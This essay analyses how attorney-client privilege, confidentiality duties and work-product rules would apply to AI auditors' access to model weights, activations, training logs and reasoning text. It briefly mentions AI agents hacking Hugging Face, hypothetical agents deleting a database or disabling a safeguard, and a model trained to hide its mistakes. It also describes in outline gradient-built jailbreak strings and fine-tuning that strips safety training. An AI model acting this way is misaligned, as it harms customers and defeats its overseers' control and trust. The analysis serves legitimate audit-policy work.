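# Attorney-client privilege and confidentiality as a model for auditors' access to AI model internals

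## Privilege, confidentiality and what an AI auditor asks to see

Attorney-client privilege is a rule of evidence that lets a client refuse to disclose confidential communications with a lawyer made for the purpose of legal advice, and stop the lawyer from disclosing them, even when a court demands it. The duty of confidentiality is separate and broader, and forbids the lawyer to discuss the client's affairs with anyone. People often confuse the two because in legal practice they mostly cover the same papers. The difference matters for artificial intelligence because external auditors, who check an AI developer's safety claims against evidence or a standard, want to examine the developer's models and files. Developers fear that this access could lead to leaks, lawsuits and lost trade secrets. Clients have similar fears about confiding in lawyers, and courts have had centuries to work out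 what protection to promise them.

Suppose an evaluator, a body that assesses a model's risks without a formal audit mandate, tests an unreleased model for a month under a nondisclosure agreement, and its staff keep notes. The developer releases the model, a user is harmed, and the user's family sues the developer. The family's lawyers then seek the evaluator's notes with a subpoena, a legal order to testify or hand over documents. Who can refuse to hand them over, and on what ground?

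Something close to this may happen soon. In October 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands of more than 50 pages each for documents on safety incidents. *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the agency would later send demands to third-party AI organisations.

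### What the privilege covers

Attorney-client privilege covers only communications between a client and a lawyer, made in confidence, to get or give legal advice. *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner* (Curl and Kshirsagar, 2026) describes a recent case that did not meet the first requirement. Bradley Heppner, a financial executive facing securities fraud charges, used the AI model Claude to draft reports on his defense strategy and later gave them to his lawyers. The FBI seized the reports in a raid. In February 2026, Judge Jed Rakoff held that they were not privileged because Claude is not a lawyer.

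Rakoff's second ground was that Heppner could not have expected confidentiality, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to pass data to regulators. Curl and Kshirsagar think this went too far, because many cloud services have similar terms and lawyers store privileged papers on them every day. But they accept the first ground, and compare Heppner to a man who discusses his case with a knowledgeable friend. That conversation isn't privileged, however discreet the friend is, because the friend isn't a lawyer, and the same applies to our evaluator.

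The privilege belongs to the client, and a lawyer cannot give it up against the client's wishes. When the client is a company, courts have to decide which employees' words count as the client's. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981). In 1976 independent accountants auditing a foreign subsidiary of Upjohn, a drug maker, discovered payments to foreign officials. They told the company's general counsel, who sent a questionnaire to managers abroad. He and outside lawyers also interviewed those managers and about 33 other people. Upjohn voluntarily reported some of the payments, and the tax authorities then demanded the questionnaires and the interview notes.

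A lower court had confined the privilege to a "control group" of senior people who would act on the lawyers' advice. The Supreme Court rejected that test. A lawyer has to learn the facts before advising anyone, and the employees who know them are often junior. (The accountants set the whole affair going, but the papers in dispute were the lawyers'.)

The rule is meant to encourage candor, since clients who fear exposure will tell their lawyers less, and the lawyers will then advise them badly. The government objected that companies would consult lawyers anyway because they face liability. The justices replied that the depth and quality of internal investigations would suffer without the privilege. They offered no evidence for this prediction about how companies behave, but anyone who wants a similar privilege for auditors will have to make much the same one.

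The lower court had also worried about a "zone of silence" over corporate affairs, and the Supreme Court had a better answer to this concern. The privilege protects communications but not the underlying facts, so a witness who declines to repeat what he told the lawyer must still say what he knows. On this reasoning, an opponent is no worse off than if the client had never spoken to the lawyer. In this case, the tax authorities had a list of the employees involved and had already interviewed about 25 of them.

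### What the duty of confidentiality covers

The American Bar Association (ABA), the main national body of US lawyers, sets out the duty of confidentiality in Rule 1.6 of its Model Rules of Professional Conduct. A lawyer may not reveal "information relating to the representation of a client" without the client's informed consent, unless the work implies permission or one of the rule's listed exceptions applies. The rule covers information from any source, including a newspaper archive or a hostile witness, and can cover even the client's name. The duty continues after the lawyer stops acting for the client.

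The exceptions permit a lawyer to disclose confidential information in certain cases, for example to prevent a death. According to *Model Rule 1.6*, a set of law-school course notes, none of them by its own terms requires disclosure. The Model Rules have no force by themselves. They matter because most state disciplinary bodies have adopted them in some form (Dorf, 2001, *Debate Over an ABA Legal Ethics Rule Underscores Lawyers' Competing Obligations*).

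| | Attorney-client privilege | Lawyer's duty of confidentiality |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Confidential communications made to get or give legal advice, but not the underlying facts | All information relating to the representation, from any source |
| Against whom | Courts, agencies and opponents who demand evidence | Everyone else; it yields to a court order |
| Who can lift it | The client, sometimes by accident, by showing the material to an outsider | The client, by informed consent |
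| Main exceptions | Communications that further a crime or fraud; disputes between lawyer and client | Preventing death or serious injury; certain financial crimes; the lawyer's own defense; other law or a court order |
| Remedy for breach | The court keeps the evidence out or orders its return | Professional discipline, or a suit by the client |

A subpoena to a lawyer can involve both privilege and confidentiality. The American Bar Association's *Formal Opinion 473* (2016) repeats earlier guidance that the lawyer must try to limit the demand on any legitimate ground, such as privilege, relevance or burden. The duty of confidentiality therefore requires the lawyer to resist the demand, but it is not itself a ground for refusing it. If the lawyer has no such ground and the court orders disclosure, the lawyer must hand over the papers.

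An evaluator's nondisclosure agreement also creates a duty of confidentiality, but one based on a contract rather than a professional code like the lawyer's. In *In Re: Cusumano v. Microsoft* (1998), the First Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers most of New England, considered how far such an agreement protects information from a subpoena. Michael Cusumano of MIT and David Yoffie of Harvard had interviewed more than 40 current and former Netscape employees for a book they were writing on the competition between Netscape and Microsoft over web browsers. They had promised Netscape in writing to disclose its proprietary information only under a court order, and only after giving Netscape notice and a chance to object. Microsoft, which was defending itself against the government's antitrust suit, subpoenaed the professors' notes, tapes and transcripts, hoping to show that Netscape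 had caused its own troubles.

The professors kept their interview records, but not because of the confidentiality agreement, which expressly allowed for a court order. The First Circuit applied a balancing test. The party seeking the material must first show that its claim of need and relevance is not frivolous. The party holding it must then show its reasons for withholding it, and the court weighs the two. Microsoft had a real need, but it already had the manuscript, which named the people quoted, and could have questioned them itself. The professors had no part in the antitrust suit, and companies would stop talking to scholars if a rival could later obtain the transcripts. The judges declined to decide whether the professors had a privilege, and the trial judge kept the power to inspect particular items in private and order them produced if a specific need arose.

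An AI evaluator could make most of the same arguments. It would also be outside the lawsuit, it bargained for its access, and the developer, as the defendant, can answer many of the plaintiff's questions directly. But the First Circuit reserved this protection for people who gather information to inform the public. An evaluator that publishes its findings has a fair claim to qualify, while one that reports privately to the developer has a much weaker claim. And if the evaluator's notes record tests that nobody else ran, the plaintiff can argue, as Microsoft could not, that the information isn't available elsewhere.

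Confidentiality agreements gave less protection in the First Circuit's *United States v. Trs. of Boston College* (2013). The college had promised strict confidentiality to people who gave interviews about their part in the Northern Ireland conflict. A commissioner acting for the United States subpoenaed interviews about one victim, for eventual transfer to UK authorities. The trial court ordered the college to hand over 85 interviews, and the appeals court upheld only part of that order.

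So in the opening example, neither the evaluator nor the developer can cite a rule that exempts the notes from disclosure. The evaluator can still argue relevance, burden and perhaps the balancing test, and the developer can join in if the contract requires that it be notified.

### Work product and trade secrets

Work-product protection covers material that a party or its representative prepares because of expected litigation. The Supreme Court announced it in *Hickman v. Taylor* (1947), reasoning that lawyers would stop writing things down if their opponents could read their files. As the Court explained in *Upjohn*, an opponent can get ordinary work product by showing a substantial need for it and no way to obtain the equivalent without undue hardship, but material that reveals a lawyer's mental impressions, such as notes of what witnesses said, requires a far stronger showing. The protection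 extends to a party's consultants, so it might cover the work of an evaluator that a developer's lawyers hire after an accident because they expect a lawsuit. Notes from a routine test before release almost certainly would not qualify, since nobody wrote them because of a lawsuit.

A trade secret is information that has value because others do not know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to guard. Model weights fit this definition closely. But trade-secret law mainly gives the owner a claim against people who steal or misuse the information, and a court can still order its disclosure in a lawsuit. The usual compromise is a protective order, which limits who may see the material and what they may do with it. In the browser case, Microsoft pointed out to the First Circuit that it and Netscape, bitter rivals, had already given each other highly sensitive information under such an order.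 Trade secrecy has one advantage over privilege for auditing, which is that an owner can normally show a secret to an outsider under a nondisclosure agreement without losing legal protection. A client usually loses the privilege by showing privileged papers to an outsider.

All this is US law, and courts elsewhere apply different rules. English courts extend privilege to in-house lawyers, but in *Three Rivers (No 5)* (2003) the Court of Appeal read "client" narrowly, so what an ordinary employee tells the company's lawyers may fall outside legal advice privilege. In *Akzo Nobel Chemicals v Commission* (2010) the EU's Court of Justice held that a company's exchanges with its in-house lawyers are not privileged in the European Commission's competition investigations, because an employee lacks an outside lawyer's independence. The Commission could therefore obtain a memo from a developer's own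 general counsel in a competition case, even if a California court would treat the memo as privileged.

### What auditors ask to see

An auditor with black-box access can only send a model queries and read its responses. White-box access lets the auditor inspect the model's internal workings. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) added a third kind, "outside-the-box" access to training data, code, documentation and the results of internal tests. As far as the public knew at the time, outside audits of the leading companies' models had used black-box access and limited documentation.

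Casper and colleagues argue that auditors need more than queries, because a model has far too many possible inputs to test. Queries can find failures but not rule them out. A developer who knows the test questions can also correct the answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. In 2021, Google told the European Union that there would always be better methods than direct access to source code, such as input/output auditing. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. Even if Google was right about source code, the same might not be true of weights, since a neural network's code contains almost nothing of what the network has learned.

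"Model internals" here means weights, activations and gradients. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model behaves. An auditor who can work on them directly can disturb the model's internal representations instead of searching for the right prompt, which may expose a backdoor, a hidden behavior that only a particular trigger sets off. Activations are the values the network computes as it processes an input. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who suspects that a model panders to its users' politics. An auditor who can only query the model has to collect conversations and look for pandering. Access to activations also lets the auditor train a simple classifier to predict from them whether the user is conservative or liberal. If the classifier fails, that is much stronger evidence against pandering than finding none in the conversations.

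Gradients measure how a model's output would change if its input or weights changed slightly, so an attacker can use them to decide what to change. Programs that follow gradients find strings of gibberish that defeat a model's safeguards and that no human tester would think to type. Researchers built some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 this way, using full access to openly available models, and then tried them on the closed ones. Auditors who are allowed to fine-tune a model, which means training it a little further on new examples, can see what it can still do despite its safety training. A small number of harmful examples can undo that training almost entirely.

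Auditors also ask for things that are not strictly internals, such as the raw reasoning text that a model writes before it answers. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, note that this text can reveal capabilities and risks that the final answer does not. A model might work out a dangerous procedure in full and then decline to give it, and an auditor who saw only the refusal would conclude that the model lacked the capability. The text is imperfect evidence, though. Casper and colleagues cite research in which language models' explanations of their decisions tended not to match how the models had reached those decisions.

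Auditors can use training data to trace where a problem came from. Researchers who searched widely used datasets found hateful and sexual content, and material related to child abuse, that earlier users had overlooked. Auditors can learn from internal reports which tests the developer ran, what it found and whether it acted on the findings, and can then focus on what it left untested. Brundage and colleagues would add incident reports, meeting notes, decision logs and interviews with staff.

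Some of the people arguing for deeper access would use it themselves. Three of the 2024 paper's authors worked at Apollo Research, which evaluates models, and Apollo staff also contributed to the 2026 paper. But Casper and colleagues concede that some black-box attacks on language models compete well with white-box ones, that methods for interpreting internals are imperfect, and that nobody had yet scaled up a thorough analysis of a large network. Their claim that white-box access helps to find more problems is well supported, but in 2024 it was still mostly a hope that such access could let an auditor certify the absence of problems.

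### What developers fear

Theft is the most obvious worry, because anyone who copies the weights has the product and could strip out its safeguards. Casper and colleagues describe a technical remedy for much of this risk, "de facto white-box" access, in which the auditor sends analyses to run on the developer's own servers and never receives the weights. Such access needs careful design because, although a small subset of the weights may be harmless to share, certain combinations of weights and activations could let someone reconstruct the model's parameters. For deeper work, auditors can work on site, as nuclear inspectors do.

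Developers also fear that audits could help their rivals, since a few auditors may serve several competing companies. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that what an auditor learns at one company could reach another. They suggest dividing an audit so that no one person sees everything, and borrowing "clean teams" from corporate mergers. These teams see confidential information but take no part in the decisions it could influence. Casper and colleagues argue that a developer's own employees may be the greater danger, since competitors regularly try to hire them.

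Legal liability is harder to remove by technical means. Internal reports and an evaluator's notes can show what a company knew about a danger and when, which is what a plaintiff or regulator wants to prove. In October 2026, according to Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks*, California's attorney general served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI over the cybersecurity risks of its models, including an incident in which its AI agents hacked the platform Hugging Face. A company also cannot count on keeping such material confidential once it reaches a court. The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026) describes a federal judge's order to release chat records linked to a school shooting, with most redactions removed. That dispute was about whether records in a court file could stay secret,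 not about privilege, but a developer's lawyers will have noticed it.

Secure servers don't protect audit material from a subpoena, and a nondisclosure agreement offers little protection. Brundage and colleagues list nondisclosure agreements, liability for breach of contract and professional sanctions for careless auditors as the legal safeguards for auditors' access. These are all duties of confidentiality, which bind the auditor but don't prevent a court from ordering disclosure. They also point out that evidence can help a company. A company that behaved responsibly may one day want to show a judge a favorable audit, and for that it needs an auditor who can testify.

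## Why model weights handed over are not privileged communications

A developer cannot bring the model itself under attorney-client privilege by giving a copy to its lawyers and having the auditor work for them, because handing an existing thing to a lawyer does not make it privileged. The main authority is the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Fisher v. United States* (1976).

### The accountants' papers in *Fisher*

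In each case, an agent of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) interviewed taxpayers about possible civil or criminal liability. The taxpayers then collected their accountants' papers and gave them to their lawyers. The IRS issued summonses to the lawyers for the papers, but the lawyers refused to produce them.

The lawyers relied mostly on the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government to force people to testify against themselves. The justices rejected this argument because the summons compelled the lawyer, not the taxpayer, to act. But stopping there would have given clients a reason to keep papers away from their lawyers, so the Court also considered the attorney-client privilege, although the taxpayers had barely argued it.

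The privilege keeps relevant evidence from the court, so the justices confined it to disclosures that clients might not make without it. A taxpayer who gives his lawyer an existing document takes no new risk if the IRS could already have demanded it from him. He will hand it over with or without a privilege, so the privilege does not cover it. But if the law lets a client withhold a document, his lawyer may withhold it too, since otherwise the client would do better to keep it himself.

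The Court then decided that the taxpayers themselves could not have refused to give the IRS the papers. The Fifth Amendment covers only testimony, and the Court had already held that blood and handwriting samples are not testimony. The accountants had prepared these papers, which contained no statements by the taxpayers. A company would have an even weaker case, because the Court had repeatedly enforced subpoenas for business records despite claims of self-incrimination by the person holding them.

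Like the accountants' papers, weights exist before the developer consults anyone, and if a court could order the developer to produce them, it could also order the developer's lawyer or auditor to do so. Even if Congress created an auditor's privilege on the same terms as the attorney-client privilege, it would not cover the weights.

This reasoning should also reassure developers a little. Showing weights to an auditor doesn't make them much easier to subpoena, because a plaintiff could already demand them from the developer. One exception is a checkpoint (a copy of the weights saved during training) that the auditor keeps after the developer deletes it. Auditors who work on the developer's servers avoid this problem because they never hold a copy. An audit adds to a developer's legal exposure mainly through what people write during it.

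### The employees' answers in *Upjohn*

Five years later, in *Upjohn*, the U.S. Supreme Court protected questionnaire answers because employees had written them for the company's lawyers. The employees answered on their superiors' orders, about matters within their duties, and knew the company wanted the information for legal advice. The company then kept the answers confidential. None of the answers existed before the lawyers asked for them, and without a privilege some managers might never have written them.

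Suppose a manager had stapled an old bank record of a payment to his answer. The IRS could have obtained the bank record, as in *Fisher*, but not the answer. It could also have questioned him about the payment under oath.

Some litigants stretch this distinction between facts and communications too far. McGuireWoods' *Upjohn's Potentially Ambiguous Statement Leads Another Litigant Astray* (2025) describes a former Colorado deputy sheriff who sued her employer for failing to accommodate her hearing disability. She sought the notes of the county's lawyer who had investigated her claim, citing the statement in *Upjohn* that the privilege does not extend to facts. That rule allows an opponent to question witnesses and seek the original records, but not to read a lawyer's notes merely because they contain facts.

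A recent dispute over training data involved all of these distinctions. In 2018 an OpenAI employee downloaded pirated books from Library Genesis. OpenAI made two datasets from the books, used them to train GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, and deleted them in 2022. When authors sued, OpenAI's lawyers wrote that it had deleted the datasets because it no longer used them, and later argued that the reasons for the deletion were privileged. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang held that OpenAI had waived its privilege, partly because it had given a reason. Judge Sidney Stein set her order aside in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2026). He held that OpenAI had not waived privilege by saying the datasets were no longer in use, because that statement revealed no legal advice.

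OpenAI therefore kept its conversations with lawyers about the deletion confidential. But Stein criticized its counsel for telling a witness not to answer a question about non-privileged facts related to the reasons for the deletion. OpenAI had recovered versions of the datasets and given them to the authors.

### Six items from a developer's files

The table applies the requirements of the privilege, and *Fisher*'s point about existing documents, to six things an auditor might see. *AI Privilege and the Legal Services Crisis* (Roth and Wexler, 2026) explains that conduct a lawyer merely witnesses is not a communication. "Before" means before the developer consulted its lawyers.

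| Item | Is it a communication? | Made for legal advice? | Did it exist before? | What protection remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | No | No | Yes | Trade-secret law, protective orders, objections to relevance and burden |
| Activations | No | No, even if a lawyer watches the run | Only if someone recorded them | As for weights; perhaps work product for a lawyer's choice of inputs |
| Training log | Mostly not, though staff may add comments | No | Yes | As for weights |
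| Raw reasoning text | It reads like one, but no client is writing to a lawyer | Rarely | Usually, if the developer kept it | As for weights, plus users' privacy; perhaps privilege or work product if someone was using the model to prepare for a lawyer |
| Engineer's email to counsel about an incident | Yes | Yes, if it asks for advice or supplies facts for it | No, though its attachments may have | Privilege for the email, but not for the facts or existing attachments |
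| Interpretability report commissioned by counsel | Yes | Depends on why counsel wanted it | No, though the model did | Perhaps privilege or work product for the report, but not for the model |

Any protection for weights and logs has to come from the last column, but it can be strong. In *X Corp. v. Apple Inc* (2026), X and its sister company xAI complained that Apple had unfairly made ChatGPT the only chatbot built into the iPhone, and they demanded OpenAI's source code. A magistrate judge of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas refused. He held that the code was not relevant to whether Apple had unlawfully excluded a rival. Even if it had been, the plaintiffs would first have had to try to get the information they needed without it.

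That decision concerned source code, but a developer could raise the same two objections to handing over weights. Their strength would depend on what the lawsuit is about. A family that blames a model's behavior for an injury could show that the model's internals are relevant far more easily than a rival could in a dispute over phone software. Copyright plaintiffs have already obtained a good deal of training data through discovery. Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025) reports that a court ordered OpenAI to produce a full dataset used to train GPT-4, after OpenAI had offered only the documents above 20,000 words. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let the plaintiffs see the datasets Meta had used for fine-tuning, even though these appeared to be, as Meta argued, only subsets of data it had already handed over. A privilege would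 have defeated these requests no matter how relevant the data was.

Activations fit *Fisher* less neatly, because most of them don't exist until someone runs the model. If a developer's lawyer asks for a run after an accident, the resulting activations are new, but they are still not a communication. The lawyer has watched a machine operate, much as she might watch an engineer restart a failed pump, and an opponent with access to the same model and inputs could obtain much the same numbers. Her choice of inputs, however, may show which theory of the accident she is testing, and a court might protect that choice as work product if she made it because she expected a lawsuit.

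The engineer's email has the best claim to privilege of the six, but only if the engineer is really consulting a lawyer. In October 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over Slack messages in which its staff discussed deleting Library Genesis in a channel that included company lawyers. According to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI loses yet another discovery motion* (2025), which quotes the order, the great majority of the messages contained no request for legal advice. The only contribution from the lawyers came when one of them changed the channel's name from "excise-libgen" to "project-clear". Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Produce Slack Messages About IP Risks, Data Deletion* (2025) adds that Wang rejected OpenAI's confidentiality claims for most of the documents at issue, which also included emails about how it trained its models.

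Copying a lawyer into a technical thread probably does not make the thread privileged. If an engineer tells counsel that an agent has deleted a customer's database and asks whether the company must report it, that message probably is privileged, but a plaintiff can still get the agent's log and ask the engineer under oath what the agent did.

Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behavior from its internals. An interpretability report mixes measurements with judgment, like the interview notes in *Upjohn*. Upjohn's general counsel testified that his notes recorded the substance of people's answers, along with his beliefs about their importance and further questions they suggested. A report for counsel might conclude that a certain pattern of activations appears when the model conceals an error. If the report is protected, which depends on why counsel hired the outside expert,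 counsel can withhold that conclusion from the plaintiff. But the pattern remains in the model, and another expert with access could find it.

### Whose words are they?

Clients and their lawyers are people or organizations, and the law treats a model as neither. A developer could object that a company isn't a natural person either, and that *Upjohn* let it communicate through junior employees because they knew the facts. In a company that uses AI agents for much of its work, an agent may be the closest thing to a witness. If counsel asks such an agent why it disabled a safeguard, is its written reply the client's answer to its lawyer?

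Counsel questioning an AI agent needs to know what happened in order to advise, as counsel did in *Upjohn*. But the employees in *Upjohn* could have kept quiet to avoid trouble, and the privilege made them more likely to talk. An agent doesn't fear a subpoena, so nobody needs to promise it secrecy to get an answer. A court would more naturally treat counsel's questions and the agent's replies as part of counsel's own investigation, and they might be work product if counsel was preparing for a lawsuit. The agent's original logs would still be available to the other side.

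Raw reasoning text is the item most likely to mislead people, because it looks like private thought and can include doubts, plans and apparent admissions. But even a person's private thoughts are not privileged merely because they are private. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over portions of its president's journal. Reasoning that a model writes while fixing a customer's spreadsheet has a much weaker claim to privilege than a diary, since it isn't anyone's request for legal advice.

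In *Fisher*, Justice William Brennan agreed with the result but wanted the Fifth Amendment to give private papers more protection. He thought people would stop writing down their thoughts if the government could compel them to hand over the paper. A developer could make a similar argument about reasoning text, since it might keep less of the text if every line could end up in court, and that would be a loss to auditors. But Brennan was defending the privacy of individuals, and he accepted that the constitutional privilege does not cover corporate records.

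He also repeated the Court's earlier remark that a lie detector measures changes in the body but may in effect extract testimony. A classifier that an auditor trains on a model's activations to detect deception is a fair technical comparison, but the legal comparison fails because the Fifth Amendment protects a person accused of a crime from having to incriminate himself, and the model is not the accused.

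Reasoning text may be protected when a person uses the model to get help from a lawyer. Roth and Wexler think Judge Rakoff was wrong in *Heppner* to dismiss the privilege claim just because Claude is not an attorney. Courts already protect some exchanges with interpreters, accountants and other non-lawyers if the client needs them to get legal advice, and the client may choose these helpers himself. On this view, a client who used a chatbot to organize facts for a meeting with his lawyer might have a valid claim. Roth and Wexler also think work-product protection could cover a party's own exchanges with a chatbot.

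If they are right, an engineer who uses an in-house model to prepare an incident summary for counsel might be able to protect the whole exchange, including the model's reasoning, depending on the engineer's purpose. The reasoning text from the incident itself would be no more protected than before.

### Other people's data

A privilege that belongs to the client alone fits model internals poorly, because some contain other people's words. Reasoning text often repeats what a user typed, and training data is largely the work of people who have never dealt with the developer.

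OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law* (2025) opposed an order to give news publishers 20 million ChatGPT conversations. It argued that this would invade the privacy of millions of users who were not parties to the case, and that the publishers conceded that more than 99.99% of the conversations had nothing to do with their claim of copying. The district court upheld the order. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), the court noted that users had given OpenAI their data voluntarily, and it thought that even conversations that reproduced none of the publishers' work might bear on OpenAI's defenses. The logs were de-identified, so users' names would not appear. The users' privacy carried some weight, but it didn't give them, or OpenAI on their behalf, a right to refuse disclosure.

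Courts have disagreed about whether weights also contain other people's work. In November 2025, the High Court in London ruled on a claim by the photo agency Getty Images against Stability AI, which developed an image generator. The judge found that the weights store none of the photographs and are purely a product of patterns learned in training, according to Wilkins (2025), *High Court decision on the Getty Images (US) Inc. and Others*. That supports treating weights as an artifact rather than a set of documents. But in July 2026 a Munich court ordered the music generator Suno to stop storing six musical works as parameters inside its model, according to PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case*. The cases involved different models and copyright laws, and neither country's position is settled. A judge gave Getty permission to appeal, as Tobitt (2025) reports, and Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno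 AI* (2026) notes that an earlier Munich ruling against OpenAI is under appeal.

The New York City Bar Association's *The Intersection of Artificial Intelligence, Privacy, and Privilege* gives a technical reason why both findings could be right. A model is more likely to retain text almost word for word if it appears many times in the training data. Something that one user typed once will probably leave a negligible trace, and answering a question does not change the weights. The bar association concludes that many privilege disputes will depend on the stored chat log rather than the trained model. A songwriter may therefore have an interest in the weights, while a user who confided in a chatbot has more reason to worry about the logs.

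One argument against giving a developer a privilege over its internals is that it could then withhold evidence that a songwriter or an injured user needs to prove a claim against it. A client who withholds a letter to his lawyer also deprives his opponents of evidence, but the letter at least contains the client's own words.

### Choosing and explaining as communication

A developer has one good argument left, which is that a serious audit involves communication as well as the delivery of a file. The developer's engineers decide which checkpoints to show, explain what went wrong with each and tell the auditor where to look. On this argument, that is the kind of candor a privilege is supposed to encourage.

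*Fisher* gives this reply some support. The U.S. Supreme Court recognized that producing papers communicates something apart from their contents. The person producing them concedes that they exist, that he has them, and that he believes they are the ones the government asked for. This didn't help the taxpayers, because the IRS already knew about the papers and learned almost nothing from the act of handing them over. A developer might reveal much more. If nobody outside the company knows that a checkpoint from March failed a safety test, giving that checkpoint to an auditor is itself an important disclosure.

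The Court made this point about the Fifth Amendment, which companies cannot invoke, so its reasoning would have to be borrowed for a new privilege between developers and auditors. Suppose a legislature created one, and a developer gave its auditor the March checkpoint with a memo suggesting that a batch of fine-tuning data taught the model to hide its mistakes. If a user later sued, the privilege would cover the memo, the engineers' conversations with the auditor, and perhaps the list of checkpoints they chose. It would not cover the checkpoint, the fine-tuning data or the log of the failed test. The engineers would still have to testify about what they knew of the model's behavior.

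This protection would help a developer more than the equivalent helps most clients. Any competent accountant can read a ledger, but a checkpoint consists of numbers that mean nothing to a jury without an expert's explanation. In *Upjohn*, the government complained that its witnesses were scattered across the globe. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted that using the company's questionnaires would have been more convenient, but held that convenience did not overcome the privilege. Opponents should do their own investigating, and a plaintiff suing an AI developer could in principle do so by hiring an expert to study the checkpoint.

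In practice, the plaintiff's expert may be unable to examine the model, because the expert might need computing power that only the developer can supply, or the developer might have deleted the checkpoint after the audit. The auditor's explanation could then be the only good evidence left. A court can override ordinary work-product protection for that kind of need, but not attorney-client privilege. A legislature that copied the privilege for auditors would at least have to require developers to preserve the models they had shown auditors and to let an opponent's expert run them.

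## When a duty of silence ends but the privilege remains

In some cases a lawyer may warn the police about a client, but prosecutors still cannot make the lawyer testify against that client. An AI auditor who finds a serious danger before a model is released must decide whether to warn anyone, and may later have to give evidence about it, with much less law to rely on. The clearest example of the lawyers' rule is *Purcell v. District Attorney for Suffolk District* (1997), decided by the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court.

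### The arson threat in *Purcell*

On June 21, 1994, Joseph Tyree consulted Jeffrey Purcell, a lawyer at an organization that represents low-income people in Boston. Tyree had recently lost his job as a maintenance man in the building where he lived, and a court had ordered him to leave his apartment. He threatened to burn the building down. After long deliberation, Purcell told a police lieutenant about the threat. When constables and police arrived the next day to evict Tyree, they found gasoline on a hallway floor, disconnected smoke detectors and several bottles with wicks attached.

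Prosecutors charged Tyree with attempted arson and subpoenaed Purcell to testify about the conversation. A judge blocked the subpoena, and the trial ended with a hung jury. The prosecutors tried again before the second trial, and another judge ordered Purcell to testify. He took the matter to the state's highest court.

Nobody in the case disputed that Purcell was entitled to warn the police. The state's disciplinary rules let a lawyer reveal a client's intention to commit a crime and the information needed to prevent it. But the court held that this permission "tells us nothing about the admissibility" of what he had revealed. Whether a court can compel a lawyer to disclose something depends on the privilege, since the disciplinary rules cover only what he may volunteer.

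The prosecutors relied on the crime-fraud exception, which removes the privilege when a client uses a lawyer's services to commit or plan a crime or fraud. The court recognized the exception but read it narrowly. It would apply to a client who asks how to burn a building and still collect the insurance, but not to one who only says he will burn it, because he isn't asking for help. The prosecutors had to show that Tyree more likely than not wanted Purcell's help with the arson, and their evidence was insufficient.

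The court also worried that if warning of a client's threat could make a lawyer a prosecution witness, lawyers would hesitate to warn, or would caution clients in advance that some disclosures might not stay confidential. Clients would then say less, and lawyers would hear about fewer threats that they might have talked clients out of. The court therefore held that the privilege covers a threat made while seeking legal advice, unless the client wants help to carry it out. It sent the case back without finally deciding whether Tyree's words met that test.

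Prosecutors asked the court to reconsider in *In re Grand Jury Investigation* (2009). A father who had lost a ruling in a child-protection case left six messages on his lawyer's answering machine after one in the morning, saying he knew where the judge lived and that she had two children. The lawyer told the judge. Prosecutors argued that the messages had nothing to do with legal advice, but the court held that they were privileged, partly because clients need room to express their anger at the legal system. As in *Upjohn*, the justices were predicting how people would behave. They cited no data, and Purcell had given his warning before the court promised that prosecutors could not use it against his client.

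### Therapists who warn and therapists who testify

Courts have faced the same problem with psychotherapists. According to a lawsuit by Tatiana Tarasoff's parents, Prosenjit Poddar told a psychologist at the University of California in 1969 that he was going to kill a young woman, whom the psychologist could easily have identified as Tarasoff. At the psychologist's request, the campus police briefly detained Poddar, but they released him because he seemed rational. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and two months later Poddar killed her.

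The Supreme Court of California's *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976) allowed the parents to sue the therapists. A therapist who concludes that a patient presents a serious danger of violence, or who should have under the standards of the profession, must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Depending on the case, that may mean warning the victim, calling the police or taking other steps. A therapist in California may therefore have to disclose a threat where Purcell could have kept quiet.

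*Tarasoff* was about the duty to warn, while the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Chase* (2003) dealt with a psychiatrist's testimony after she had given a warning. Steven Chase showed his Oregon psychiatrist, Kay Dieter, a list of names that included two FBI agents and told her he had thought about injuring or killing the people on it. She consulted her supervisors and her clinic's lawyers, then told the local police and later the FBI. At Chase's trial for threatening federal agents, she testified about what he had said in their sessions.

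The judges held that Dieter had been right to warn the authorities, but that the trial court should not have let her testify. A warning protects people from possible future harm, whereas testimony usually proves a past act, and the patient may no longer be dangerous by the time of the trial. They also thought patients would trust a therapist much more if she could reveal what they said only to protect someone, and not to help convict them. Chase's conviction stood anyway, because the jury had acquitted him of the threats Dieter described and convicted him of one he made to a telephone operator at the clinic.

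In other jurisdictions, the privilege can end too. The Tenth Circuit, another federal appeals court, lets a therapist testify if the threat was serious and disclosure was the only way to prevent harm. California's evidence code removes the privilege when a therapist has reasonable cause to believe that a patient is dangerous and that disclosure is necessary. The state has a similar rule for lawyers. The Contra Costa County Bar Association's *My Client has Threatened to Injure Somebody* advises that a California lawyer who reveals a client's plan for a life-threatening crime may have to testify against the client. Several of the leading AI developers have their headquarters in California, but its legislature could not give auditors the protection Purcell had simply by copying the state's rule for lawyers.

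### When a lawyer may speak

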